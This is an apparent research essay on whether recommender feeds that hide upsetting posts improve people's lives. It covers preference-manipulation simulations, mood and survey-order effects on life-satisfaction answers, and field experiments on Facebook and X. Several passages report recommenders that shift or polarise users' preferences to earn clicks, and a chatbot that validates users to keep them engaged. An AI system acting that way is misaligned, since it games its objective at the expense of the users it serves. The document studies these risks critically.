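Uğurel and Yabe (2026) face a similar problem in recommending places to go in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*. Nobody can observe what a traveller would have experienced without the recommendation, and withholding recommendations at random on a large scale raises ethical and commercial concerns. They therefore used a simulation, where they could compute outcomes both with and without the recommendation.

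One of their criteria, regret, would in principle detect harmful hiding. They define the regret of a recommendation as the benefit of the best available option minus the benefit of the recommended one. The best available option can be a post the system never showed, so regret rises when the system hides the post a person most needed. A real platform would still have to estimate the value of that post without asking anyone who had missed it.

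### Ninety users who dislike a post and ten who value it

Suppose 100 people could see a post. Seeing it lowers whatever measure the system uses by 1 point for 90 of them and raises it by 5 points for the other 10. The net change is −90 + 50 = −40 points, an average loss of 0.4 per person, so a system with one ranking for everyone will hide the post. It would show the post only if the 10 gained more than 9 points each.

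A personalised system scores higher on its own measure, with a total of +50, because it shows the post to the 10 people who like it and hides it from the other 90. Each person gets the result that scores best for them. People who hold the minority view may not notice that it is being suppressed, since the post appears in their own feeds and is well received there. But the view never reaches the majority, as with the accusation against the mayor.

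Who sees the post can depend on the measure. Suppose that 30 of the 90 would be annoyed at first but would later judge the post worth 2 points to them. The total for considered endorsement is then −60 + 60 + 50 = +50, so a common ranking shows the post, and a personalised one shows it to 40 people instead of 10. The author loses those 30 readers if the personalised ranking targets mood instead. To find them, the system has to show the post to some of the 90 and ask later.

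Reducing survey answers to yes or no further disadvantages posts that matter a great deal to a few people. Suppose 10 of 100 people each gain 12 points from a post and the other 90 lose 90 points in total. The net gain is 30 points, so even a single ranking shared by everyone should show the post. With yes-or-no answers, the system records only that 10% approve.

Personalisation also depends on the system identifying the 10. In the model by Fedorova and colleagues, a recommender that learns too little about the minority doesn't show them the post either, so nobody sees it.

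### People who want two things at once

Some researchers attribute the problems with feeds to a conflict within users, and their models provide the best formal case for preferring users' considered judgements to their behaviour. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform to a party host who refills a bowl of crisps after seeing a guest finish it. The guest may have loved the crisps or may have been hoping someone would take the bowl away.

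In their model, each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self, and what the reflective self wants counts as the user's real preference. The user goes through a stream of items. Each is worth v to the reflective self for as long as she still wants more, and takes time that would be worth W elsewhere. After each item there is a chance q that she still wants more. There is also a chance p that the item hooks the impulsive self, which moves straight on to the next item whether or not the reflective self would rather stop. Kleinberg and colleagues call p "moreishness". The expected benefit S and the expected number of items T are

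S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

The first term of S is what she gains while she wants to be there, and the second is what she loses by staying on afterwards. With v = 3, W = 1 and q = 0.5, increasing the moreishness of the feed has these effects:

| Moreishness (p) | Items viewed (T) | Benefit to the user (S) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
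| 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
| Above 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

As p rises to 0.8, sessions grow longer, and the platform may conclude that users are happier. Above 0.8, the user's reflective self expects to lose by opening the app at all, so she quits. Longer sessions can also come from a higher q, which is a good sign because she stays longer while she still wants more. The platform can't tell a higher q from a higher p by session lengths alone. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) makes the related point that behavioural signals disproportionately reflect fast, emotional reactions, so systems that learn from them learn what people react to.

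In this model, upsetting posts differ both in how strongly they hold attention and in how much they are worth. A video of strangers screaming at each other in a car park may be hard to stop watching but worth nothing afterwards, while the water report is easy to scroll past but worth a lot. A ranking by engagement promotes the video, and a ranking by mood may well remove both. Telling them apart requires a judgement of their worth, which only someone who has seen them can make.

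Kleinberg and colleagues recommend surveys mostly for finding out whether engagement and benefit rise and fall together on a given platform, because surveys yield orders of magnitude less data than behaviour does. If satisfaction rises with session length at first and then falls, the content is probably both valuable and hard to stop consuming. They also warn against minimising the time that users regret spending, since a platform would fully meet that target if nobody opened the app. But their surveys cover only the session that took place, so users would give a pleasant, mildly useful evening the same rating whether or not the system hid something far more useful.

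*The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) extends the model to users who choose what to engage with in order to steer the algorithm. Suppose someone spends ten minutes on a tempting item whenever she opens one, and four minutes on an item she values more. For an engagement-driven system to favor the valuable items, she must open fewer than 40% of the tempting ones, giving up some immediate enjoyment each time she refuses. Shirali proves that only users who plan far enough ahead benefit from doing this. Others end up serving the objective the algorithm is built to maximize. Giving users a way to signal disinterest that takes a little effort, such as an extra click, greatly reduces how far ahead they need to plan.

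Letting users steer what they are shown is useful when they see too much of something. It helps less with omissions, because users have to know what kind of content to steer towards. Shirali mentions a therapy chatbot that keeps people talking by validating their feelings, even when this delays their progress. Someone who has never heard a therapist disagree with him may not know to steer towards disagreement.

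### Systems that change the preferences they are scored on

What people see affects what they want, so a system can raise its score by making people easier to please. So far we have ignored this by assuming that the user's preferences stay fixed.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, simulated users who chose items according to their preferences, which gradually moved towards whatever they expected the feed to offer. Users with certain preferences behaved more predictably, so the system could get more engagement from them. One recommender aimed only for the next response, and another used reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method, to maximise engagement over the whole interaction. The long-term recommender scored 7.49 on engagement, against 5.71 for the short-sighted one. But judged by the preferences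 users had at the start, the long-term recommender scored −0.08 and the short-sighted one 1.99, because the long-term recommender had shifted users' preferences towards ones it could satisfy.

The researchers then trained a version that also had to score well by users' initial preferences and by the preferences they would have developed with a random feed. Its engagement fell to 5.28, while its score by the initial preferences rose to 6.21. The random-feed standard is relevant to hiding because a random feed includes the posts that a ranking would hide. It is crude, though, since few people would want their tastes formed by a random sample of everything online.

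Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, found a stranger strategy, in which a simulated recommender made users more partisan and got more clicks later. The recommender offered each user 30 articles from left-wing, centrist or right-wing sources and earned a reward for every click. Following some research on polarisation, the simulation assumed that articles from the opposing side make people more partisan. With left-wing users, the recommender spent roughly the first quarter of the session identifying their politics. It then showed them mostly right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked, for the second quarter, and left-wing articles, which they now clicked more often, for the second half. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It didn't try to polarise centrists, because it couldn't shift their views.

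Here the system showed people unwelcome views to harden them against those views, so a feed can contain a lot of dissent without serving dissenters. The manipulation was unnecessary, because a simple strategy earned similar rewards by recommending at random for the first third of the session and then sticking with whichever source had done best.

Both teams designed their simulations so that manipulation could be rewarded, and both acknowledge that real users are more complicated. Carroll and colleagues noted in 2022 that nobody had measured how much manipulation occurs in practice. The simulations show that ordinary training methods can find manipulative strategies where they exist, but not how often they exist.

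Both simulated systems optimized for engagement, but the same argument applies to mood and endorsement. If people who rarely meet disagreement come to find it more upsetting, then hiding dissent increases D in the model above, which increases the apparent benefit of hiding the next dissenting post. Endorsement could also shift, since someone used to a calm feed may come to judge calm posts worthwhile and critical ones a waste of time. Neither effect is certain, because some people become curious about what they are missing.

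*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) addresses the more general question of which version of a person a system should serve. In one example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but seeing them would make him a believer who wants more. The first exposure lowers his score by 100 points, and each later one raises it by 100. A system that adds up how Bob feels at each step, much as a mood target does, will convert him whenever it looks more than two steps ahead. A system that counts only the final Bob's preferences, as a retrospective survey does, has even more freedom to change him, because it ignores his earlier objections. Using only Bob's initial preferences avoids this conversion but can lock him into whatever he believed when those preferences were measured.

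Shortening the period a ranking system optimizes over is not a reliable fix. It gives the system less chance to manipulate users slowly, but it also leaves out delayed harms. Such a system will always choose clickbait, because users lose trust in the feed only after that period ends.

The strongest objection to these models is that they make users too passive. Mollabagher (2025), in *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems*, considers users who sometimes deliberately ignore recommendations to keep their preferences from drifting. Many people do scroll past posts on principle, and models that leave them out probably exaggerate how much a feed can change people's preferences. But ignoring recommendations protects people only from the posts they are shown. It can help Bob, who can refuse to open a conspiracy video, but not the mayor's supporter, who never sees the posts that are hidden.

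Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives in their 2024 paper and found flaws in all of them. The most cautious objective allows a policy only if every version of the person prefers it to the system doing nothing. That would rule out hiding the water report, since the mother who has read it would object. But suppose the mayor's supporter would rather not see the accusation, yet would be glad afterwards to have seen it. The rule then allows neither showing it nor hiding it, and the system must do nothing. In a feed with a thousand candidate posts and room for a hundred, someone still has to decide which posts he sees when the system does nothing.

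## Survey experiments on mood and life satisfaction answers

A platform that wanted higher life satisfaction scores would find it much easier to hide upsetting posts for ten minutes before the survey appears than to improve its users' lives. Whether this would work depends on how much people's answers about their whole lives reflect what they have just felt or read. Schwarz and Strack (1999), in *Reports of Subjective Well-Being*, argue that people have no stable answer to recall and instead form a judgement on the spot from whatever information comes to mind. If they are right, a mother who has just read about lead in the school's water will rate her life lower than she would have before reading it.

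### A soundproof room and a few rainy days

The best-known evidence comes from two experiments in *Mood, misattribution, and judgments of well-being* (Schwarz and Clore, 1983). In the first, 61 undergraduates each sat in a small, dark, soundproofed room and described a happy or sad event from their lives in detail. They then rated their satisfaction with life as a whole. The experimenters had told some students that the room tended to make people tense and depressed, others that it made people elated, and a third group nothing. Students who had described a sad event reported lower life satisfaction, unless they could blame the room for how they felt.

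In the second experiment, an interviewer phoned 84 people, some on the first sunny days of spring and some during a spell of rain. She didn't mention the weather to one group, asked a second about it in passing, and told a third that the study was about weather and mood. In the first group, average life satisfaction was 6.57 out of 10 on sunny days and 4.86 on rainy ones. The gap disappeared in the other two groups. Schwarz and Clore concluded that people treat their current mood as information about their lives, but discount a bad mood once they notice that something irrelevant has caused it.

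In their 2003 retrospective *Mood as Information*, Schwarz and Clore distinguish moods from emotions such as anger. A mood usually has no obvious cause, so people easily mistake it for a reaction to whatever they are judging. Anger is normally about something in particular, so people are less likely to misread it until it fades into general irritation. On this account, a single infuriating post about the mayor might affect a life satisfaction answer less than the vague gloom left by an hour of bad news.

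The weather gap is suspiciously large, at about 1 SD. Simonsohn (2015), in *Rain & Happiness*, points out that people who married in the past year and people who were widowed in it differ by only about 1.5 points on the same scale. Rain would have to affect life satisfaction by more than that difference. The groups were also small, with about 14 people in each, because the study divided 84 people between two kinds of weather and three ways of opening the call.

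### Larger samples and much smaller effects

Lucas (2018), in *Reevaluating the Strengths and Weaknesses of Self-Report Measures of Subjective Well-Being*, reports that studies of mood and life satisfaction had an average of 11 people per group. By the rule n = 16/d², groups of that size can reliably detect only effects of about 1.2 SD or larger, so any significant result was likely to be a very large one. The effects in these studies typically ranged from 1 to 2.5 SD. Lucas finds this implausible, because a sad memory changes the life satisfaction answer by first lowering mood, so its effect on the answer should be smaller than its effect on mood. *The Manipulation of Affect*, a meta-analysis of 874 samples and 53,509 people, reports that mood-induction procedures have an average effect of 1.32 SD on feelings themselves.

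Yap and colleagues repeated the mood experiments nine times, with samples five to ten times as large as the originals. Lucas reports that the effects were mostly not significant and averaged about 0.15 SD, less than a tenth of the original average.

If a procedure that moves mood by 1.32 SD moves life satisfaction answers by 0.15 SD, then raising mood by 1 SD should raise those answers by roughly 0.11 SD. This ratio could easily be off by half, because the nine studies may have shifted mood by more or less than the average procedure does. By this estimate, if hiding upsetting posts raised mood by 0.1 SD, life satisfaction answers would rise by about 0.011 SD, and a company would need roughly 120,000 people in each group to detect the change.

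Other kinds of self-report seem similarly robust. *The Influence of Affective State on Subjective-Report Measurements* describes experiments that successfully put people in good or bad moods, but changed their answers about work, health and personality little or not at all. Job satisfaction was one of a few possible exceptions, which is a reason for some caution, since life satisfaction is also an overall attitude.

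The weather result has held up no better than the mood results. Lucas and Lawless (2013) compared almost a million Americans' life satisfaction answers with the weather and found no systematic effect. Weather that was unusually sunny or cloudy for the season made no difference either, nor did a change from the days just before.

Feddersen, Metcalfe and Wooden (2012), in *Subjective Well-Being*, did find an effect of weather on life satisfaction, using an Australian survey that interviews the same people repeatedly. They compared each person's answers on different days, using weather readings from close to the time of the interview. An increase of 1 SD in sunshine raised life satisfaction by 0.012 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Even between the best and worst combinations of sun, air pressure and wind in their data, the difference in life satisfaction was only 0.32 points.

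The economists present this as robust evidence that weather matters, while Simonsohn describes the effect in the same data as basically zero. They disagree mostly about what counts as small. Feddersen and colleagues compare the effect of daily weather to that of acquiring a mild disability, which lowers life satisfaction by only 0.055 points in their data. Unemployment lowers it by only 0.2 points, so even small effects look important by comparison.

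Simonsohn also considers whether design differences could explain why the original result didn't replicate. For example, the 1983 study used days chosen for their effect on mood, while later studies used the whole year. But the 1983 gap came mainly from low answers on rainy days, and those days were much like the days before them. He concludes that current weather has little or no effect on reported life satisfaction, though the theory that people use mood as information could still be right.

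Studies elsewhere have also found small effects. *Can sunshine make you happier* (Dolan, 2025) found that life satisfaction among nearly 30,000 people in China was slightly higher on sunnier interview days. Sunshine after the interview was not associated with life satisfaction, which makes a coincidence less likely. *The impact of daily weather conditions on life satisfaction* also found a significant effect in Canada, but it was small compared with the effects of major social and economic factors. *Happiness in the Air* (2015) found that air pollution in China lowered short-term happiness and increased depressive symptoms but left life satisfaction largely unchanged. Hiding upsetting posts could similarly produce a clear improvement in mood but hardly any in life satisfaction.

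### Political questions and the life ladder

The largest well-documented distortion of a life satisfaction measure came from the order of questions in a survey. From January 2008, Gallup phoned about 1,000 randomly chosen American adults every day and asked where they stood on the Cantril ladder. Because it was an election year, interviewers first asked about politics, such as whom the respondent planned to vote for or whether the country was heading in the right direction. Deaton reported the distortion in *The financial crisis and the well-being of Americans* (2012), after analysing around a million of these interviews to see how the 2008 crash had affected people's lives.

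Gallup had noticed odd jumps in the scores when the political questions changed, so from 6 January 2009 it asked a random half of each day's respondents the political questions first and started the other half with the ladder. Those who had just answered the political questions placed themselves about 0.6 of a step lower. The standard deviation of ladder answers is about 2 steps, judging by the sampling error Deaton gives, so the effect is roughly 0.3 SD. This is smaller than the 1983 effects but is based on tens of thousands of people.

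| Comparison in Deaton's analysis | Difference in ladder steps |
|---|---|
| Political questions first, against none | −0.6 |
| The same, with a transition question in between | Less than 0.1 in size |
| Unemployed people, against full-time employees | −0.8 |
| December 2010, against January 2008 (corrected) | −0.08 |
| Predicted effect of 5 points more unemployment and 5% less income | −0.06 |

The distortion is about as large as the fall in the average ladder score during 2008, in the financial crisis, and more than seven times the fall that remained at the end of 2010. Three-quarters of the population would have to lose their jobs for unemployment to lower the average by the same amount.

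On 6 April 2009 Gallup added a transition question after the political ones: "Now thinking about your personal life, are you satisfied with your personal life today?" The question turned respondents' attention back to themselves, and the gap between the two groups shrank from 0.6 of a step to less than 0.1. In August Gallup also dropped the question about how things were going in the country, leaving only the one about approval of President Obama, and the two groups became indistinguishable.

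Before Deaton corrected the data, the ladder seemed to show that Americans had fully recovered from the crisis by spring 2009, while unemployment was still rising. The largest jump in the three years came the day Gallup added the transition question. A real improvement of that size would have required income per person to more than double.

About 16 questions later, people who had heard the political questions were still 3.6 percentage points less likely to be satisfied with their standard of living. They also reported slightly more stress, anger and worry during the previous day, by 1.7 points at most, but no less happiness or enjoyment. The emotion questions came after the ladder question and asked about yesterday, so their answers don't show how respondents felt while answering the ladder question.

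The questions may therefore have lowered people's answers by worsening their mood, or by leading them to consider the state of the country when they judged their own lives. Deaton and Stone (2016), in *Understanding context effects for a measure of life evaluation*, found that the question about the country's direction lowered people's ladder answers only if they disapproved of that direction. Either explanation fits this result, since people who disapproved would have both worse feelings and worse thoughts.

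Ordinary changes in mood do not seem to change ladder scores much. In Deaton's data, Americans felt more enjoyment and less stress at weekends, but their average ladder score was essentially the same every day of the week.

### Clearing the feed before the survey

Seeing a ladder question after reading a political post is similar to what happened in Gallup's interviews. The effect is probably weaker, because people scroll past many posts without thinking about them, whereas an interviewer makes them answer. But even if removing political posts just before a survey raised scores by only a tenth of Gallup's effect, or 0.06 of a step, a platform could detect the gain with about 18,000 people per group. By Deaton's estimates, a gain that size is as large as the benefit of reversing a severe recession. A team could report it in good faith without having improved anyone's life.

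If unsettling posts affect answers the way Gallup's question about the country does, hiding them will mostly raise the answers of people who are unhappy with how things are going. Some of those people may need political news in order to change something.

Companies can guard against the effect of passing mood on survey answers by asking at a different time. Feddersen and colleagues found little evidence that the weather three or six hours before an interview affected reported life satisfaction, which suggests that at least some such effects fade within hours. A platform could send the survey the next morning, outside the app, to users in both versions of the test. If the gain from hiding unsettling content appears only when the survey comes straight after a session, hiding it has probably changed users' answers without improving their lives.

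A transition question also helps. The World Happiness Report (2013) estimates that Gallup's version removed over 80% of the distortion, but warns that such questions can introduce other distortions and might, for example, lead people to think mainly about their personal relationships. In the experiment in *Unpacking the determinants of life satisfaction*, students who first rated separate areas of their lives reported higher overall satisfaction, and their answers varied less. A company can therefore raise its score by changing the questions before the ladder, without changing the feed, so both versions of a test need the same questionnaire.

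### Answers that are stable from year to year

People's life satisfaction answers vary somewhat between surveys, but less than they should if people invented them from scratch each time. In a study that Lucas describes, people answered the same single question at the beginning and end of an hour-long interview, and the two answers correlated at 0.62. Both answers correlated about equally well, at 0.40 to 0.50, with the same people's answers from earlier years, so the intervening questions hadn't made the second answer noticeably worse. Estimates from long-running surveys suggest that about 67% to 75% of the variation in single-question answers is reliable, and the rest is error or passing influence.

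Eid and Diener tracked mood and life satisfaction over three months. Mood fluctuated considerably, while life satisfaction changed little, and those changes were only weakly related to changes in mood. One likely reason is that most people already think about their health, family and work when they judge their lives, so reminding them of these topics has little effect on their answers. Topics they consider irrelevant to their lives don't affect their answers even after a reminder.

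This stability supports comparisons between people, but it gives less assurance that a platform can't shift everyone's answers. If everyone's second answer falls by 0.6 of a step, the correlation between the two surveys stays the same, so a reliability study could have missed Gallup's distortion. Random good and bad moods also cancel out in a large sample, but a platform that hides unsettling content from every feed before the survey pushes all the answers in the same direction.

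Scores also return to where they were because people get used to many changes, and their moods seem to adapt more fully than their judgements of life. Americans reported as much happiness and smiling at the end of 2010 as at the start of 2008, although unemployment was about twice as high. Worry and stress had almost returned to their earlier levels. Ladder scores track national income much more closely than daily happiness does, so Deaton concludes that people can get used to being poor and still recognise that their lives are going badly.

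A two-week test may overstate the lasting relief from hiding bad news, because users get used to a calmer feed. Adaptation can also conceal harm, since a family that loses money because it missed a warning may feel normal again a year later but still have less money.

### Mood reports and memories of mood

Mood reports also have weaknesses. Experience sampling asks people the same questions repeatedly, and Lucas cites evidence that this changes how they answer. In one study, people who rated their personality in several situations reported larger differences between the situations than people who each rated it in only one, perhaps because they assumed the researchers wanted to hear about differences. A mood slider that appears repeatedly in a feed could exaggerate the effect of individual posts in the same way, although comparing two randomly assigned feeds removes the part of the error that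 both groups share.

Robinson and Clore argue that people can inspect a current feeling directly and recall specific episodes to report a recent one. For the more distant past, people rely on beliefs about how they usually feel in such situations. Someone who believes that social media makes people angry may therefore report feeling angry while using it over the past week, even if they felt calm every evening.

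People also give too much weight to the most intense moment and the end of an episode when they remember it, as in the experiment with cold water. Suppose a user is surveyed after a 20-minute session in which her mood stays at 60 out of 100, except for one minute at 20 while she reads an upsetting post. Her average mood is 58. If she remembers the session as the average of its worst moment and its last, she will rate it 40. Hiding the post would raise her average mood by 2 points and her survey rating by 20.

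The order of posts also matters under this rule. If the upsetting minute comes last, she remembers the session as a 20, and moving the post to the middle doubles her rating without hiding anything. Real memories don't follow the rule this exactly, but training a system on end-of-session ratings still rewards it for removing the most upsetting post and finishing with something pleasant, even if the post it removes is the water report.

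Daily diaries avoid some of these problems, but Lucas finds that ordinary questions about life overall agree with friends' assessments and other relevant measures at least as well as diaries do. Measuring feelings closer to the moment gives better information about short-term changes, but has no clear advantage for learning how well someone's life is going in general.

### What a 7 means to different people

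Two people with equally good lives can give different answers because one never uses the top of the scale. In a randomised test this causes little trouble, since both groups will contain about the same number of such people. It becomes a problem when the treatment changes how people use the scale.

Experience with a survey can by itself change how people answer life satisfaction questions. Feddersen and colleagues mention early findings from the Australian survey that men's life satisfaction answers became lower and less varied as they took part in more rounds. They also found that the effect of weather weakened with experience, and that it almost vanished for narrower questions, such as those about job or health. They infer that people rely on passing impressions when a question is hard to answer, and judging a whole life is harder than judging a job.

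People may also redefine the steps as their circumstances change, which some researchers call scale norming. When people say that life has improved but give about the same score as before, they may be misremembering the past, or they may now require a better life to answer 7. A feed could have the opposite effect by lowering expectations, as with the cleaner who never sees what others earn. Asking the next morning or adding a transition question wouldn't correct this, because her standard stays low while the posts stay hidden.

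### Months of bad news

The experiments on mood and question order lasted minutes, and weather studies mostly compare days. They can measure how much a passing influence distorts an answer, but none tested the effect of receiving different information for months. The closest evidence in this literature is Deaton's account of the financial crisis, which is suggestive but not experimental.

The corrected ladder followed the stock market, with a correlation of 0.46 between daily values, even though most Americans had no financial stake in it. Satisfaction with living standards fell about twice as much in households with incomes below $4,000 a month as in richer ones, and it fell before the main rise in unemployment. Deaton suspects that frightening news, repeated throughout the media, made people expect worse to come.

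If he is right, a feed that hid economic news in the autumn of 2008 might have kept its users' ladder scores higher for months. That might not have helped them, since a worker who postponed buying a car because of the news may have been better prepared when his employer cut jobs the following spring. But the data can't separate the effect of the news from the effect of the events, because everyone lived through the same crash and no researcher had randomly assigned some people to hear less about it.

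## Field experiments that change which posts people see

Because a feed can differ from one person to the next, researchers can hide some posts from a randomly chosen group and compare that group's survey answers with those of people whose feeds are unchanged. Such experiments provide the most direct evidence of how hiding content affects a measure, but there isn't much of it. For years only the platforms could run them, and the most famous one caused a scandal.

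### Facebook's emotional contagion study

For a week in January 2012, Facebook withheld some emotional posts from users' feeds without telling them. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) reported the results for 689,003 people in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*. Software labelled a friend's post negative if it contained at least one word from a list of negative words, and used a list of positive words in the same way. One group had some negative posts hidden, and another had some positive posts hidden. Each time a user loaded the feed, the system left out each such post with a probability between 10% and 90%, depending on the user. Comparison groups had posts hidden at random, so the results don't just reflect seeing fewer posts.

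Adam Kramer, who worked at Facebook, later objected to the word "hidden", because the posts stayed on friends' pages and could appear the next time the user loaded the feed. But a user would have had to check each friend's page to find out what was missing.

The researchers counted positive and negative words in users' own posts and did not ask users how they felt. Among people who saw fewer negative posts, the share of negative words fell by 0.07 percentage points, or about one word in every 1,400 they wrote, and the share of positive words rose by 0.06 points. Among people who saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words fell by 0.1 points and the share of negative words rose by 0.04. The largest of these effects was about 0.02 SD. A study needs about 40,000 people per group to detect an effect that small, by the rule n = 16/d², and this one had about 155,000 per group.

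A change in people's words may not reflect a change in their mood. Someone whose feed is full of weddings and holidays may keep her own bad news to herself and feel worse for it. Counting single words is also crude, since "not happy" contains a positive word. The study is therefore weak evidence about mood, but better evidence that a platform can detect, and so select for, a change in emotional tone far too small for any user to notice.

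Users found out when the paper appeared in June 2014, more than two years after the experiment. The researchers had treated acceptance of Facebook's data use policy as informed consent, but journalists soon pointed out that the policy hadn't mentioned research at the time of the experiment. The journal's editor published an expression of concern that Facebook might not have fully followed the principles of informed consent and the right to opt out, but noted that, as a private company, Facebook didn't have to follow the federal rules on research. Cornell University, where Jeffrey Hancock worked, had decided that its ethics board didn't need to review the project, because Facebook had run the experiment for its own purposes.

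The public anger only partly resembles a failed disclosure test. People learned about the hiding and rejected it, but many of them objected to being experimented on, and nobody showed them the particular posts they had missed. Kramer's account of the motive is more informative. He wrote that Facebook worried that friends' negativity might lead people to avoid the site. That worry gives a company a commercial reason to hide a friend's sad news, even from people who would want to know about it.

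### Demoting hostile political posts on X

In the summer of 2024, Piccardi, Hancock and colleagues recruited users of X who agreed to let a browser extension reorder their feeds, and 1,256 of them completed the study. The team also asked participants how they felt. Feeds stayed unchanged for three days, and the treatment then ran for seven. One experiment, with 727 people, demoted hostile political posts, and a parallel one, with 529, added more of them. Each had its own control group.

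A language model checked every political post for eight features and flagged those with at least four. The features included dislike of the other party's supporters, support for political violence, distrust of people in general and a one-sided treatment of political facts. The flagged posts made up about a third of the political posts in participants' feeds and 10.6% of everything they saw.

Some of those posts were probably threats that few people would miss. But the features tended to cluster, and one cluster was dislike, distrust, reluctance to mix with the other side and one-sidedness. A post could reach the threshold with those four alone, without supporting violence or anything undemocratic. A furious but accurate accusation against the popular mayor might well qualify. The researchers didn't ask participants whether they wanted to see the posts the extension demoted.

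Each post moved down by its original position times its number of features times 10, so a post in third place with four features moved down 120 places. Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University that the team demoted posts rather than removing them because of possible "censorship concerns". The demotion still produced the 91% drop in exposure described earlier.

Participants whose feeds had fewer hostile posts rated their anger 5.05 points lower than the control group on the 100-point slider, and their sadness 3.68 points lower. In the experiment that added hostile posts, anger rose by 5.13 points and sadness by 4.38. Calm moved almost 3 points in the expected direction in both experiments, but neither change was statistically significant, and excitement hardly changed. These figures come from the 2024 preprint. The final version, *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic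 social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, *Science*, 2025), also reports that negative emotions changed in surveys within the feed but not in the survey after the experiment.

### Where the mood question appeared

The timing of the mood question affects how much the five points mean. In the control group, the extension placed the question straight after a hostile post. In the treated group, the question appeared in the same place, but the hostile post had moved far down the feed. The result compares people who had just scrolled past a hostile post with people who hadn't. Jeanne Tsai, a psychologist on the team, says in Stanford University's *Social media research tool lowers the political temperature* (2025) that such posts make people feel bad "the moment they see it".

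The second experiment suggests that this timing explains much of the effect. Adding hostile posts raised exposure by only 23%, yet anger rose by about as much as it fell in the first experiment, which cut exposure by 91%. If anger depended on the total number of hostile posts, the 91% cut should have had a much larger effect. But both experiments compared surveys that followed a hostile post with surveys that didn't, so an immediate reaction would produce similar results in each. This inference isn't certain, because feelings towards the other party also changed by similar amounts in the two experiments, and participants reported those feelings a day after the study ended, when they weren't reacting to a post they had just seen.

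How much better people felt over a whole session depends on how long the anger lasted. If it faded when the post left the screen, average anger would fall by about half a point, because hostile posts made up about a tenth of the feed. If it lasted until the next hostile post, average anger would fall by nearly the full five points. A platform that ranked by a slider like this could get most of the gain by hiding hostile posts just before it asked the question.

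Despite this uncertainty, the experiment is good evidence that hiding content improves reported mood. The researchers assigned people at random and registered their analysis in advance, and the effect was in the same direction in both experiments.

### Emotions recalled after a week

The final survey asked about emotions felt "while reading social media like Twitter/X last week", according to the data files for *Reranking partisan animosity*. That wording also covered other social media, which the extension didn't alter.

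Recalled anger fell by 0.12 on a scale from 1 to 5, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.26 to 0.02. Anger in the feed fell by about 5% of the slider's range, which is equivalent to a change of −0.20 on this scale. That is inside the interval, so recalled anger may have fallen just as much, but the study was too small to establish it. If recalled sadness had fallen in proportion to sadness in the feed, it would have changed by about −0.15, which is outside its interval of −0.11 to 0.14. The comparison is rough because the slider measured how strong a feeling was, while the later survey measured how often it occurred.

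A company that judged its feed by this survey would have found no reliable gain from demoting hostile posts. The recalled measure was harder to raise than the slider, but that may only be because it is less sensitive. Nothing in the result suggests that people, when recalling their week, held what they had missed against the feed.

### People didn't notice what had moved

At the end of the study, 74.2% of participants said they had noticed no effect of the extension on their experience of X. The share was 73.4% among those whose feeds had lost most of their hostile posts and 76.4% in that experiment's control group, where no posts had been moved. The researchers also trained a classifier to predict from people's written answers whether they had been in the treatment or the control group, and it did no better than chance.

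The chance of finding out, π in the model of how scores change, seems to have been close to zero here, even though participants had agreed to let researchers change their feeds and had just used the changed feeds for a week. Ordinary users who don't know about any change would have even less reason to look for one. However, the question was about the extension's effect, so some participants may have noticed a calmer feed but attributed it to a quiet week in politics.

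Hiding the posts also had a benefit outside the four measures, making participants feel 2.11 points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale. The researchers compare this to undoing three years of growing hostility in the United States. The change may benefit people in the other party even if it doesn't benefit the user.

Reports differ on whether the calmer feed reduced engagement. The preprint found no significant change in time spent, likes or reposts. But The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, which covers the version in *Science*, reports that people with the calmer feed spent less time on X and liked fewer posts.

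### Negative web pages and mood

Kelly and Sharot found a similar effect on mood outside social media, in *Web-browsing patterns reflect and shape mood and mental health* (2024). In one experiment, some participants browsed negative web pages and others neutral ones. Those who read the negative pages reported worse moods afterwards. When they could browse freely, they also chose more negative pages than the other group.

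If a feed works the same way, hiding an upsetting post could improve a user's mood both by sparing her the post and by making her less likely to look for others. This might help someone who reads about disasters until two in the morning. It could also stop a mother who has seen the first vague report about the water at her son's school from looking up the test results.

Kelly and Sharot also tested labels that showed whether a search result was likely to make people feel better or worse, without hiding any results. Participants chose more of the pages with positive labels, and those who read such pages were in better moods afterwards. Labels give users a choice that silent demotion doesn't, but labeling a report on lead in the water "likely to make you feel worse" would omit the reason to read it.

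### Five rankings over six months

Beckwith points out in *Platform-independent experiment shows tweaking X's feed can alter political attitudes* that a week is too short to show whether effects last. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer and larger experiment, which tested five rankings on Facebook, X and Reddit from September 2024 to February 2025. It had 9,386 participants, including 2,729 in the control group. Researchers had submitted three of the rankings to a competition, and the organisers chose the other two. Four rankings aimed to reduce hostility between the parties and the fifth to increase knowledge of the news, so none was meant to improve people's mood.

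Participants answered surveys when they joined, in the week before the November election and in the week before the January inauguration. To measure recalled experiences, Stray and colleagues took four questions from an ongoing survey called the Neely Social Media Index. For each platform, they asked whether in the last two weeks the person had:

- experienced a meaningful connection with others
- witnessed or experienced something that affected them negatively
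- learned something useful, or something that helped them understand something important
- witnessed or experienced content they considered bad for the world

Participants could answer yes, no or not sure. The researchers combined the answers into one index, where a higher score means better experiences. They also gave participants the WHO-5 well-being questionnaire.

| Ranking | Change to the feed | Neely index (SD) | WHO-5 (SD) |
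|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved compassionate, curious and well-reasoned posts up | −0.025 | −0.006 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same and moved insults, threats and outrage down | −0.016 | 0.003 |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones predicted to appeal to both parties | −0.010 | −0.013 |
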